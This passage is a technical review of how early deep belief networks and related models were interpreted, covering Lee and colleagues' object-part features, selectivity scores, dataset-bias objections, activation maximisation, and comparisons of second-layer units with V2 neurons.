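Lee and colleagues found the object parts in another set of networks, each trained on a single Caltech-101 category. For each network, they kept the first layer that they had trained on natural scenes and trained two more layers on top of it, using up to 100 images from the category. The second layer had 40 filters of 10×10 and the third had 24 filters of 14×14. Nobody marked where the objects or their parts were in the images.

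Lee and colleagues identified the second-layer filters as object parts in networks for faces, cars, elephants and chairs. The third layer combined these parts into what they call "more complex, higher-level features", or simply "objects" in their introduction. They report similar results for most of the other categories. Elephants and chairs are harder than faces because their shapes and viewpoints vary more between pictures, but the networks still learned their parts fairly reliably.

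Some of this progression is due to the network's design. With a pooling ratio of 3 after the first layer and 2 after the second, a first-layer unit covers a window of 10×10 pixels, a second-layer unit 39×39 and a third-layer unit 120×120. For the classification test, Lee and colleagues had scaled their images to 150 pixels on the longer side. If they used a similar size here, a third-layer window would cover most of an object. Each layer's units cover a larger area than those in the layer below, whatever the images contain, and training only determines which patterns the filters match at that scale.

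The training images had a large effect on those patterns. The second layer learned contours and corners from natural scenes but object parts from images of a single category, so even within this study, second layers did not always learn object parts. The two second layers also differed in their filters, since one had 100 with 29-pixel windows and the other had 40 with 39-pixel windows, but it is hard to see how those differences alone could turn corners into parts of a face.

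### How selective the individual features are

A filter can look like part of a face when visualized without responding much more to faces than to anything else. To test for this, Lee and colleagues measured how well individual features distinguish between categories. Most research on object recognition at the time scored sets of features together, which gives little information about any single feature.

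The networks trained on faces, motorbikes and cars were each shown new images from all three categories. A feature's score is the area under its precision-recall curve. To get this curve for faces, one ranks the images by the feature's value and moves a threshold down the ranking. Precision is the share of images above the threshold that are faces, and recall is the share of all faces that are above it. Suppose there are six images, two of them faces, and a feature ranks the faces first and third. Precision is 1 when the threshold passes the first face and 2/3 when it passes the second, so the area is about 0.83. A feature that ranks every face above every other image scores 1. A feature unrelated to faces scores about the share of faces in the test set, which is 0.33 if the three categories are equally common.

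| Layer | Faces | Motorbikes | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.39 ± 0.17 | 0.44 ± 0.21 | 0.43 ± 0.19 |
| Second | 0.86 ± 0.13 | 0.69 ± 0.22 | 0.72 ± 0.23 |
| Third | 0.95 ± 0.03 | 0.81 ± 0.13 | 0.87 ± 0.15 |

These are averages over the features in each layer, with the spread between features after the ± sign. Selectivity rises from layer to layer in all three networks. In the third layer of the face network, almost every feature is close to 0.95. In the second layers of the other two networks, the spread is above 0.2, so some features there must be much less selective than average.

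Each feature in this test summarises how strongly one filter responds somewhere in one region of the image, so it is not quite a hidden unit. Lee and colleagues divided each group's map of activations into regions and took a high quantile of the activations in each region. They chose the region size and quantile to maximise the average information that the features carry about the category. This choice uses the category labels and favours high scores, although it does so for every layer.

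Lee and colleagues computed the activations with five rounds of mean-field inference, which passes probabilities up and down between the layers. A second-layer activation could therefore reflect information about the whole image from the third layer. The effect was probably small, because Lee and colleagues found that a single upward pass gave similar activations in most cases.

A larger concern is that the score measures selectivity for a category, not for a part. A second-layer feature in the face network could score 0.86 whether it responds to eyes, hairlines or a type of shading common in portraits. The scores support the claim that higher features are more specific to faces, but the claim that they detect particular parts of faces still depends on the pictures.

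It is also unclear how much of the increase is due to depth. The first layer learned from natural scenes, whereas the second and third layers of the face network learned only from faces, so the rise from 0.39 to 0.86 coincides with a change of training set. The second and third layers learned from the same images, but the third layer's windows are three times as wide, which could account for some of the rise from 0.86 to 0.95. A single layer with 120-pixel filters would be a useful comparison, because a unit that covers most of an object receives more information about its category regardless of depth.

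### The choice of training images

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) objected that it isn't surprising for the 2009 network to learn features of faces when every training image contains a face. They found the result interesting but wrote that it requires "a certain degree of supervision during dataset construction", because the training images are aligned, homogeneous and from one selected category. Andrew Ng co-wrote both papers, so the criticism came partly from within the original group.

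The objection is stronger for whole objects than for parts. A person who collects a hundred pictures of faces has chosen which kind of object the network will learn, and that choice provides most of the information a label would. But the person has not specified that faces have eyes or where the eyes are. The network had to learn from the images that certain patterns of edges recur, and to that extent it learned the parts without supervision.

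Alignment makes those patterns much easier to find. A shared filter can match an eye anywhere in the image, but only at roughly the size and angle it learned. If the faces varied widely in size and pose, each eye would produce a different pattern of edges, and 40 filters might not be enough to cover them.

*Dataset Issues in Object Recognition*, by Ponce, Berg and colleagues, had already shown how uniform the Caltech-101 images are. It presents the pixel-by-pixel average of all the images in each of 100 categories. Many of the objects are easy to recognise in these averages, which would have been nearly uniform blurs if the objects had varied in position and pose. A crude method that compares small greyscale images pixel by pixel and picks the nearest match reached 16% accuracy on the dataset, compared with about 1% for guessing.

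Lee and colleagues had a partial answer in their 2009 paper, which Le and colleagues do not discuss. They trained another pair of upper layers on a random mixture of images of faces, cars, motorbikes and airplanes. The second layer learned some parts specific to one category and others shared by several. Features in the third layer were more specific to single categories. The images had no labels, so Lee and colleagues describe the third layer as implicitly clustering them by category.

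For this network they measured selectivity differently, because the precision-recall score requires deciding in advance which category a feature ought to detect. They looked at the images for which a feature's value was above 0.95 and computed the entropy of the categories among them:

H = −Σ𝒸 p𝒸 log₂ p𝒸

where p𝒸 is the share of those images that belong to category c. The entropy is 0 bits if all the images are faces, 1 bit if half are faces and half are cars, and 2 bits if the four categories are equally common. If 90% are faces and the rest are divided evenly among the other three categories, it is about 0.63 bits. Lee and colleagues plotted the entropies of all the features as a histogram, and they became progressively lower from the first layer to the third.

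This measure can make a feature look more selective than it is if the feature passes the threshold for only a few images. A feature that passed it for a single image would have an entropy of 0 whatever it detected. For two images drawn at random from four equally common categories, the entropy would average 0.75 bits, although a feature that responds equally to all four categories should score 2 bits. Lee and colleagues do not report how many images each feature passed the threshold for, so the effect on the histogram is unknown.

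Even so, the network trained on mixed categories weakens the objection. It had no information about which images belonged together, but its higher features still separated the categories, so the choice of a single category can't have produced this result.

The rest of the objection still holds, because people chose the four categories and the images were tidy. Ponce and colleagues describe an older dataset, Caltech 4, with the same four categories, and report that its objects also have similar viewpoints and normalised sizes and positions. Several algorithms could tell these objects from background images with nearly 100% accuracy. Because the four kinds of object look so different and each was photographed in a standard way, they form clusters that many methods could find.

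A feature might also separate the categories without responding to the objects. Ponce and colleagues summarise an experiment on test images drawn partly from the Caltech collections, in which background features alone were often enough to identify the category. Cars, for example, usually appear with a street, a parking lot or a building. Neither of the selectivity measures Lee and colleagues used would distinguish a unit that detects cars from one that detects roads.

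The 2009 results show only that a convolutional DBN can learn object-specific features without labels when its training set consists mostly of a few kinds of object in standard poses. When trained on natural scenes, a two-layer network learned only contours and corners. Le and colleagues then used a much larger autoencoder to test whether similar features can emerge from images that nobody has sorted by category, and they found a unit that responded to faces.

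### Heads and legs in pictures of pedestrians

At about the same time, Norouzi, Ranjbar and Mori (2009) at Simon Fraser University independently developed much the same network. In *Stacks of Convolutional Restricted Boltzmann Machines for Shift-Invariant Feature Learning*, they trained two convolutional RBMs in sequence, each followed by ordinary max-pooling, which takes the highest probability in each block. Their network therefore lacks the downward path through the pooling layers that Lee and colleagues built, but this does not affect how it recognises an image.

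Norouzi and colleagues' main training set contained 2,416 image windows of 128×64 pixels, each showing a person standing roughly upright. The first layer had 15 filters of 7×7 pixels, and the second convolutional layer had 30 filters, each with a window of 26×26 pixels. They found features in the second layer that correspond to heads, feet and the upside-down V of a pair of legs. The paper shows four of the 30 features.

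In his master's thesis, *Convolutional Restricted Boltzmann Machines for Feature Learning*, Norouzi (2009) notes that the first-layer filters looked like oriented edge detectors, even though they were trained only on pictures of people. The first layer of Lee's face network would probably also have learned edges, and stayed unselective, if it had been trained on faces instead of natural scenes. The difference in selectivity scores between the first two layers is therefore unlikely to come only from the change of training set.

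Norouzi's evidence for the parts differs in kind from Lee's. He considered the higher-layer filters hard to draw, since each one has weights to 15 maps at once, so he displayed the image patches that gave the highest response. This avoids the errors of a weighted-sum picture because the actual network, including its biases, computes the responses. However, the patches came from pictures of pedestrians, so they were bound to show pieces of pedestrians. We cannot tell from them whether the head feature also responds to a clock or a road sign.

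Such false matches seem to have been common. Norouzi and colleagues explain that the background of their test images contained objects that resemble human parts, so their part features were not sufficient for finding people. They combined these features with HOG, a hand-designed description of the edge directions in each region of an image, to provide a template of the whole figure. Adding the learned features to HOG reduced the share of pedestrians missed from 11.0% to 6.6%, at a rate of one false alarm per 10,000 windows.

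The group also trained a network on MNIST, with 50 filters in the higher layer, each with a 14×14-pixel window. They showed the best patches for ten randomly selected features, a fairer sample than the ten clearest, and Norouzi remarks that the features look like digit parts. With a classifier on top, the network misclassified 0.67% of the test digits.

Sparsity was again essential. Norouzi and colleagues imposed it by fixing the biases of both digit layers at −6 rather than by using a penalty. Norouzi writes that without this, the learned filters "did not have any visual interpretation". The group also added one filter with a bias of 0, which became active on the empty background and helped the other filters learn.

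After training, Norouzi raised the digit biases from −6 to −1.2 because the classifier worked better with less sparse features. This made the units less selective, so a unit whose weighted sum is 4 turns on with probability 0.94 instead of 0.12. He reasons that a strict threshold is good for learning a feature from its best examples, while a looser one lets the classifier use poorer examples too.

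### Filling in half a face

If a third-layer unit represents an arrangement of parts, it should carry information about parts that are missing from the image. Lee and colleagues tested this with new face images from Caltech-101 in which they had set the left half to zero. The experiment depends on the two-way connections in their network. When a pooling unit receives a signal T from the layer above, the formulas for its block become:

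P(hⱼ = 1 | v, h′) = e^(Iⱼ + T) / (1 + Σₘ e^(Iₘ + T))

P(p = 0 | v, h′) = 1 / (1 + Σₘ e^(Iₘ + T))

Here h′ stands for the units in the layer above. In a blank part of the image, the four detection units of a block might each have an input of −3. Without a signal from above, the pooling unit is on with probability 0.17. A signal of 3 cancels the negative inputs and raises this to 0.80. Each detection unit is then on with probability 0.20, since all four receive the same signal. The layer above can indicate that a feature is probably present in the block, but not at which of the four positions.

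In the control condition, Lee and colleagues ran a single upward pass, and the second layer hardly responded to the blank half. They then sampled all the layers for 20 rounds, so that third-layer units activated by the visible half of the face could influence the second layer. Second-layer units also became active on the blank side, and the images reconstructed from them contained some of the missing half.

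This result is more direct evidence about the third layer than a picture of its filters, because the control shows that the filling-in depends on signals from the layer above. But it concerns the third-layer units as a group and doesn't show what any one of them represents. It also complicates the idea that a second-layer unit detects a part of a face. During an upward pass, the unit turns on if the part is visible. With signals from the layer above, it can also turn on where the image is blank, because the rest of the face makes the part likely.

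Lee and colleagues show selected examples and do not measure how accurate the filled-in halves were. In 2011 they called the result a proof of concept and acknowledged that specialised methods for completing faces, which can exploit the symmetry of faces, might do better.

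## Finding or sampling the input a unit prefers

Lee's group drew higher units by adding up filters, and Norouzi's group collected the image patches that each unit responded to most strongly. Erhan and colleagues, at the University of Montreal, wanted to check whether other methods would produce the same pictures as Lee's. They saw drawbacks in collecting patches, because it is unclear how many to keep for each unit or how to combine them, and the unit may be responding to only a small part of each one. A trained network computes a value for every unit on any input, including synthetic images. One can therefore construct the input that a unit responds to most strongly instead of searching a dataset for it.

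### Searching by gradient ascent

Activation maximisation treats this as an optimisation problem. Let g(x) be the total input to the chosen unit when the image is x, meaning the weighted sum from the layer below plus the unit's bias. With all the network's weights fixed after training, the aim is to find:

x* = arg max g(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here ‖x‖ is the size of the image and ρ is a constant. For a first-layer unit the answer is the unit's own filter. For a higher unit there is no such formula, so Erhan and colleagues search step by step:

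1. Start from an image of random pixels, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient of g with respect to the pixels, which gives how fast g would rise or fall with a small change in each one.
3. Move the image a small step in the direction of the gradient.
4. Rescale the image to the average size of the training images.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until g hardly increases.

One step size worked for all the units in a layer. Pixel values can leave the range from 0 to 1 during the search, and forcing them to stay inside it made the results worse for digits. The image found for a unit trained on digits can therefore contain values that no real digit has.

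The search finds a local maximum of the unit's activation, which may not be the highest one. If different starting points lead to different maxima, one can average the results, keep the best or display them all.

The second-layer unit from the corner example shows how the number of peaks can depend on the biases. It has equal weights to A, which detects a dark left and a bright right, and B, which detects a dark top and a bright bottom. The table gives the unit's total input for A's filter and for the weighted-sum picture, which has a dark top left and a bright bottom right. Both images have size 1.

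| Biases of A and B | Input for A's edge | Input for the corner | Where the search ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.67 | 1.49 | At the corner |
| −5 | −2.35 | −2.77 | Close to A's edge or B's edge, depending on the start |

With biases of −5, A and B turn on only when the image matches them closely, and an image of limited size cannot closely match both. Averaging the two peaks and rescaling gives the corner, which drives the unit less than either peak does. The weighted-sum picture is the corner in both rows.

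### Sampling with one unit fixed to 1

A DBN can also generate images, which provides a different kind of picture of what a unit detects. Erhan and colleagues ignore the layers above a chosen hidden unit and hold that unit at 1, the way a user of the 2006 digit network fixes a label. The other units in its layer remain free. They then alternate between sampling the layer below and resampling the free units. Every 100 rounds, they pass the current pattern down to the pixels to produce an image.

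Sampling with unit h fixed at 1 produces images from the distribution p(x | h = 1). One can look at them individually or average them. The only setting to choose is the number of samples, but the alternating updates sometimes stay near one kind of image for a long time and miss others. The method needs a generative model, so it does not work for ordinary stacked autoencoders.

Bayes' rule connects this method to activation maximisation:

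p(h = 1 | x) = p(x | h = 1) p(h = 1) / p(x)

Activation maximisation looks for the image that maximises the left side, though only approximately in a stack of several layers. Suppose that with the unit fixed to 1, the network generates almost only one image, x⁺. Then p(x | h = 1) is zero for every other image, so the right side is zero too, and x⁺ is the best input. The average of the samples is also x⁺. The samples don't all have to equal x⁺, as long as they cluster around it much more tightly than images in general do.

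If the samples are more varied, the two methods can give different results. The term p(h = 1) is the same for all images, so activation maximisation favours images with a high ratio of p(x | h = 1) to p(x). Sampling favours images with a high p(x | h = 1), which may just be common images. Suppose a unit is on 8% of the time. An ordinary 3 makes up 60% of the images generated with the unit fixed on and 30% of all the images the network generates, while an isolated curl makes up 10% of the first group and 1% of the second. The unit then turns on with probability 0.16 for the 3 and 0.80 for the curl, so sampling would produce mostly 3s even though the unit is a much better detector of curls.

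### Why the best input resembles a weighted sum

The gradient also links activation maximisation to Lee's weighted-sum picture. For a second-layer unit with bias c, let vₖ be its weight to first-layer unit k, let wₖ be that unit's filter and bₖ its bias, and let sₖ be its value:

g(x) = c + Σₖ vₖsₖ, where sₖ = σ(bₖ + wₖ·x)

∇g(x) = Σₖ vₖsₖ(1 − sₖ)wₖ

The weighted-sum picture is Σₖ vₖwₖ. The gradient is the same sum with each term multiplied by sₖ(1 − sₖ), the slope of the logistic function. This factor is 0.25 for a unit that is half on and about 0.05 for a unit at 0.05 or 0.95. If no first-layer unit is saturated (close to fully on or fully off), the factors are similar and the gradient points in roughly the same direction as the weighted-sum picture.

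Erhan and colleagues make this point about the steps of the search, but it also applies to the final picture. At the best input of a fixed size, the gradient must be parallel to the input, because otherwise a small sideways step would raise g further. The best input is therefore also a weighted sum of first-layer filters, with vₖsₖ(1 − sₖ) in place of vₖ. Activation maximisation changes how much each filter contributes and nearly leaves out the filters of saturated units. Some agreement between the two methods follows from the algebra, so it supports Lee's pictures less strongly than agreement between unrelated methods would.

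Lee's networks were sparse, with most first-layer units close to fully off for any given image. The factors therefore vary a lot between units, so the two pictures can differ, as in the second row of the corner example.

### Digits, patches and nine random starts

Erhan and colleagues applied these methods to a DBN with three hidden layers, and applied activation maximisation to a stacked denoising autoencoder of the same depth. They used 2.5 million handwritten digits, made by randomly deforming MNIST images, and 100,000 patches of 12×12 pixels from the whitened photographs that Olshausen and Field used in 1996. For the digits, they analysed the networks before any fine-tuning with labels. Labels still had an indirect influence, because the group chose the layer sizes, learning rates and noise level that gave the lowest classification error after fine-tuning.

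For each unit in the second and third layers, they ran the search from nine random starts and kept the result with the highest activation. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, and the final activations were close. This was the study's main surprise, because a third-layer unit's activation is a complicated function of the pixels and could easily have many peaks. They wrote that either they had been "consistently lucky" or the units of these networks tend to have a single dominant peak.

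The nine starting images were similar to one another. Pixels drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 have an average of ½ and an average square of ⅓, so any two such images have a cosine similarity of about ¼ ÷ ⅓ = 0.75, which is an angle of about 41 degrees. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions would be nearly 90 degrees apart. All nine searches therefore began in the same region, from noisy versions of a uniform grey image, and could have missed peaks elsewhere. The paper shows the nine results for only four third-layer autoencoder units on each dataset.

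On the digits, the best inputs for some third-layer units looked like pseudo-digits, with strokes arranged much as in a numeral but not forming a definite one. On the natural patches, some of the DBN's second-layer units detected gratings, while some units in the autoencoder's second and third layers detected corners and other complicated patterns. Erhan and colleagues also compared some units to complex cells, neurons in the visual cortex that respond to an edge at a certain angle over a range of nearby positions. A single best input can't show that a unit tolerates such changes in position.

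They then checked whether each pattern was specific to its unit by giving the network each unit's best input in turn and recording how strongly all the units responded. After rescaling to correct for units that respond to almost everything, they found that the highest values occurred mostly when a unit was shown its own pattern. This rules out the search having found one pattern that excites the whole layer. But the inputs were all synthetic, so the test doesn't show which real digits activate a unit.

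Erhan and colleagues compared the three methods by visualising 36 second-layer units of the digit DBN with each, using the 100 most strongly connected filters for the weighted sums. The average sample nearly always looked like one digit or two digits on top of each other. Activation maximisation found sharper features, and the weighted sums seemed to contain only parts of them. The group had no objective measure for this comparison and judged it by eye.

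They suggest that the sharper, part-like pictures may describe a unit more accurately, because many other units help shape each sample. The curl example supports this, because most of its samples are 3s even though the unit detects curls better than it detects 3s. The samples still show the kind of image in which a feature normally occurs.

### A second layer with clearer features than the first

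The first-layer filters of the DBN trained on natural image patches lacked the localised, Gabor-like structure that the autoencoder's first layer had learned from the same patches. Yet activation maximisation found a mixture of Gabor-like patterns and gratings in the DBN's second layer. Erhan and colleagues concluded that the first layer's appearance can be misleading, because anyone who looked only at that layer might have dismissed the network as a bad model of natural images.

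A second-layer unit can respond to a vertical edge even if no first-layer unit has a vertical edge filter. For example, two first-layer units might have filters on the same 2×2 patch. One filter has a weight of −2 at the top left and +2 at the bottom right, and the other has −2 at the bottom left and +2 at the top right. Neither resembles a vertical edge, but their sum has −2 on both left pixels and +2 on both right pixels, which is a vertical edge filter. A second-layer unit with equal weights to both can therefore respond to the edge.

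The input that most activates a second-layer unit is a weighted sum of first-layer filters, so the first layer must already have represented the second layer's Gabor patterns, distributed across its units. The sequence from edges to parts describes individual units, and a layer may carry information about edges that the next layer can use even if none of its own units is an edge detector.

The odd filters partly result from how the group chose among networks. They picked the RBM with the lowest reconstruction error, which was never one with Gabor-like filters. They also observed that contrastive divergence appears to learn qualitatively different features at different learning rates. The learning rate, as well as the sparsity penalty that Lee's group used, can therefore affect whether a DBN's first layer contains edge detectors.

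### Many peaks on larger patches

When Erhan and colleagues enlarged the natural patches from 12×12 to 20×20 pixels, the search no longer converged to a single peak. Sampling also failed, because with a unit fixed to 1, the network generated so many different kinds of image that their average was no longer meaningful.

They put this down to the greater complexity of larger patches. Digits have more pixels than a 20×20 patch (784 versus 400), but they all share a plain background and a limited set of shapes, so the number of pixels alone can't be the reason. They doubted that one could still find a simple picture of a higher unit as images get larger, but expected convolutional networks to do better. Le and colleagues later used a similar search on the face unit of a much larger network.

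A unit with multiple peaks can still have a clear meaning. A unit that detects one kind of edge at any of ten positions could have ten peaks, and the average of the ten shifted edges would be a blur. A unit that responds to several unrelated patterns could also have ten peaks. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the peaks relate to one another and what lies between them.

### The changes a unit tolerates

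Erhan, Courville and Bengio addressed this problem in 2010. In *Understanding Deep Architectures and the Effect of Unsupervised Pre-training*, a talk on the work in progress, Erhan described tools for visualising the "invariance manifold" of an upper-layer unit, which is roughly the range of inputs that keep the unit active. Erhan said that these manifolds were interpretable and could be used to compare different ways of pre-training a network.

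An established method examined only the immediate surroundings of the best input. *Algorithm details for visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances* gives its steps:

1. Find the best input x⁺ among all images of size 1.
2. Compute the Hessian of the unit's activation at x⁺, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the activation curves in every direction.
3. Keep only the part of the Hessian for directions that leave the image's size unchanged.
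4. Find the directions in which the activation falls most slowly and most quickly, which are eigenvectors of this matrix.
5. Move away from x⁺ in each direction and display the resulting images as a video.

The Hessian describes the activation accurately only near the peak. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) argues that the changes higher units tolerate are too complex for this approximation, and that activation maximisation alone gives no information about them. The 2010 study had already partly addressed this problem with what Tsai and Cox (2015), in *Measuring and Understanding Sensory Representations within Deep Networks*, describe as a numerical search for tolerated inputs farther from the best one.

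Tsai and Cox turned this idea into a measurement in *Characterizing Visual Representations within Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016). They searched at fixed angles from a unit's best input for the images that gave the highest and lowest responses. If the highest response falls slowly as the angle grows, the unit tolerates some large change to the input. If the lowest response falls quickly, the unit is sensitive to some other change. The baseline is a unit that only computes a weighted sum. Its response at an angle δ is cos δ times the maximum in every direction, so at 54 degrees it is 59% of the maximum.

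Measurements covered 3,200 units in networks with one convolutional layer and 3,200 in networks with two. Units of both kinds tolerated some changes well. The lowest response fell much faster than the baseline in the two-layer networks, but no faster than the baseline in the one-layer networks. The tolerated changes were mostly shifts in the position of stripes for one-layer units, and more elaborate changes of shape for two-layer units.

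These networks were not DBNs, and Tsai and Cox generated them at random. This makes the result a useful control. It suggests that a second layer can make units more selective without learning any object parts, so greater selectivity in a DBN's higher layers is not, by itself, evidence of what training added.

Repeated searches from random starts are a poor substitute for this kind of measurement. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) examined VGG-19, a 19-layer network trained to classify photographs. Even fairly low-level units responded strongly to a wide range of images that such searches did not reveal. For example, some responded to a repeating texture wherever its stripes fell. The nine starts in the 2009 study could therefore have agreed even if the units tolerate many changes. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) proposes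 a way to map these tolerances without using gradients.

### Whether the pictures help people predict a unit's response

The 2019 survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* credits Erhan, Bengio and their co-authors with introducing activation maximisation. The basic search has hardly changed since. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still describes it as gradient ascent on the input, although its formula does not limit the image's size.

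In larger networks, searching for the input a unit prefers tended to produce images that people could not recognise. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) therefore added regularisation, which is extra terms or steps that steer the search towards more natural-looking images. Regularised pictures are easier to interpret, but some of their structure comes from the researcher's idea of what an image should look like. The 2009 pictures have less of this problem because the search limited only the image's overall magnitude.

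*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how useful such pictures are to people. The study used Inception V1, a convolutional network trained on labelled photographs, and synthesised images with a later, regularised version of activation maximisation. Participants saw reference images for one feature, defined here as the average response of all the units that share a filter. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly, a task where guessing would give 50%. For comparison, other trials used real photographs that produced extreme responses as the reference images.

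| Experiment | Reference images | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 10 participants | Nine for the strongest response, nine for the weakest | 82% | 92% |
| Second, 23 participants | Nine for the strongest response, nine for the weakest | 72% | 91% |
| Second, 23 participants | One for the strongest response | 64% | 73% |

The synthetic images helped, but photographs helped more. In the first experiment, participants also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. Participants scored slightly higher on features that researchers had picked out as easy to interpret than on random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

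Each trial paired a photograph from the top of the feature's range with one from the bottom. This made prediction easy, so 82% is closer to an upper limit than to a typical result. The comparison also somewhat favoured photographs, because the images participants judged came from the same dataset. Borowski and colleagues respond that such pictures are meant to explain how a network handles natural images.

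If the result carries over to DBNs, it supports Norouzi's choice to display real patches. Restricting the search to existing images seems to help predict how a unit will respond to real images, although Erhan's group had called the restriction needless. The dataset still has to be more varied than Norouzi's pedestrian photographs, whereas synthetic images aren't limited to what a photographer chose.

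The last row of the table is the most relevant to DBN papers, which usually show one picture per unit. Even in this easy version of the task, people who saw a single synthetic image were right only 64% of the time.

### Whether the pictures can mislead

A synthetic image might activate a unit through a path in the network that natural images never activate. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that this is possible by altering networks so that the synthesised pictures changed completely while the response to natural images stayed almost the same. They then looked for a similar mismatch in an unaltered Inception V1.

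They chose units in the last layer because training assigns each one to a known class, such as cats. If the network processes a synthetic image of a cat as it does photographs of cats, the image should activate similar units in the layers leading to the last one. For every layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations for a synthetic image and those for photographs of the same class. They scaled the result so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

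The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, where the activations for a synthetic cat were no more similar to those for a real cat than the activations for an aeroplane were. The score rose only in the last third. The synthetic image drove the chosen unit strongly, but mostly by a different path through the network, so it is poor evidence of how the unit comes to respond to real cats.

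Nobody has reported the same check for the 2009 networks, which had only three hidden layers and far less room for separate paths. But the pictures found for their units also lie outside the range of real data, since the search worked better on digits when pixel values could go below 0 or above 1. One could easily adapt the check by comparing the first-layer activations for a unit's best input with those for the real digits that activate it most.

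Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such picture can guarantee. Suppose someone knows which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest responses, and what those responses are. If the unit could be any function that a neural network can compute, they still can't be sure of predicting its response to a new input better than by guessing the midpoint, or even of telling whether the response will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. This is a worst-case result. For each unit there is another with the same extremes that behaves very differently in between, but the proof does not show that training produces such units.

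The theorem holds even for a plain weighted sum of two or more pixels. This is consistent with a first-layer unit's best input being its filter, because the two searches allow different images. Geirhos and colleagues let each pixel vary from 0 to 1, so the best image has a 1 wherever the weight is positive and a 0 wherever it is negative. This image reveals the signs of the weights but not their relative sizes. If the search instead fixes the sum of the squared pixel values, the best input is proportional to the weights. The highest and lowest total inputs then determine the weights' scale and the bias, so the best image and those two numbers completely describe a first-layer unit.

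A second-layer unit can respond to patterns that barely appear in its best input. In the corner example with biases of −5, the search may end close to A's edge. B is then almost fully off, so its filter contributes almost nothing to the image, even though an image of B's edge activates the unit just as strongly.

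## Testing units with controlled stimuli

To test whether a hidden unit responds to either of two edges, an experimenter can show it each edge alone, then both together, and compare the responses, as a physiologist would with a cell. The experimenter chooses which properties of the input to vary, so any change in the response must come from those properties. But the test covers only the properties the experimenter thought to include.

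### Angles in area V2 and in a sparse network

Visual area V2 receives signals from V1, whose simple cells resemble first-layer filters, so it is a natural match for a second hidden layer. Ito and Komatsu (2004) recorded from 114 V2 neurons in two macaque monkeys for *Representation of Angles Embedded within Contour Stimuli in Area V2*. Each stimulus was two straight half-lines meeting at the centre of the cell's receptive field. A half-line could point in any of 12 directions, which gives 66 pairs, from sharp angles to straight lines.

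Each cell's responses form a grid called its angle profile. Each row fixes the direction of one of the angle's two lines, and each column fixes the direction of the other. Along one diagonal the angle rotates at a constant width, while along the other it widens or narrows without rotating. The number of stimuli along a row, column or diagonal that produce more than 80% of the peak response measures how much the cell tolerates the corresponding change.

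The shape of the profile depends on how the cell combines the two lines. The table lists four simple rules and the response each would produce in a cell that responds most strongly to one particular pair of lines.

| Rule | Both lines of the pair | First line with some other line | Second line with some other line | Region above 80% of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first line matters | 1 | 1 | 0 | One band |
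| Either line is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | Two crossing bands |
| The responses add up | 2 | 1 | 1 | One spot |
| Both lines are necessary | 1 | 0 | 0 | One spot |

Ito and Komatsu found cells with one band, cells with two, and 29 cells with only a very small spot. Lee and colleagues took the small spots as a sign of nonlinear computation, but a cell that just adds its responses to the two lines can also produce a small spot. Measuring the response to each line alone would distinguish these cases. Boynton (2004) noted in a commentary that some V2 cells respond to the combination but not necessarily to each line alone, which implies a nonlinear interaction between the signals from V1.

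Lee and colleagues put the second layer of their 2007 sparse DBN through the same test:

1. Draw each angle as a 14×14-pixel image.
2. Scale the contrast so that the strongest 0.5% of single bars push first-layer units above 0.5. The network had learned from photographs, whose contrast is very different from that of drawn lines.
3. Move the angles over the whole patch to find the position where the second-layer unit responds most strongly.
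4. Record the unit's response to every angle at that position, using an upward pass.

Seventeen percent of the second-layer units responded most strongly to an angle between 60 and 120 degrees, compared with 22% of the V2 cells. In an ordinary RBM stacked the same way, only 2% of units did, even though Lee and colleagues chose cases where its first layer had learned edges. The V2 figure comes from about a hundred cells, which gives it a sampling error of around 4 percentage points, so the gap between 17% and 22% could be due to chance.

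The range from 60 to 120 degrees covers a third of all possible angles. If the peaks were spread evenly, about a third of the units would fall in it, a larger share than in either V2 or the sparse network. The 17% is therefore not evidence that the layer specialises in corners. The comparison with the ordinary RBM is more informative, because it shows that the sparsity penalty affects what the second layer detects, as well as what the first layer detects.

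Lee and colleagues also compared how much the units and the cells tolerated changes in either line and in the angle's width and orientation. They judged that the distributions matched fairly well along many of these dimensions but did not report a statistical test.

They left some units out of the comparison, as Ito and Komatsu had done with cells that responded weakly. They generated smooth random blobs and excluded every unit that responded more strongly to a blob than to any angle, having set the contrast of the blobs so that this would remove about 5% of the units. The exclusion hardly affects the result, since even if none of the excluded units peaked between 60 and 120 degrees, including them would lower the 17% only to about 16%. But because the chosen contrast determined how many units were excluded, the experiment does not measure the share of units that respond best to something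 other than lines.

The test also helps to check the weighted-sum pictures. In the four profiles that Lee and colleagues printed and described as fairly typical, the unit responded most when the angle's lines aligned with its most strongly connected first-layer filters. For these units, at least, adding up filters gave roughly the right picture, even though it left out the biases.

A second experiment used more varied shapes, including single bars, angles, arcs, circles and tri-stars, in which three lines meet at a point. These were modelled on the shapes that Hegdé and Van Essen had shown to V2 cells. Many units responded mainly to one class of shape. More units responded most strongly to acute angles than to obtuse ones, and far fewer responded most strongly to tri-stars. V2 cells showed the same order.

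### The same angle statistics from stacked K-means

Algorithms much simpler than the RBM can learn both edge filters and V2-like angle responses. Hu, Qi and Zhang stacked two layers of K-means clustering in *Hierarchical K-Means Algorithm for Modeling Visual Area V2 Neurons*. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2014) developed the result further in *Modeling response properties of V2 neurons using a hierarchical K-means model*.

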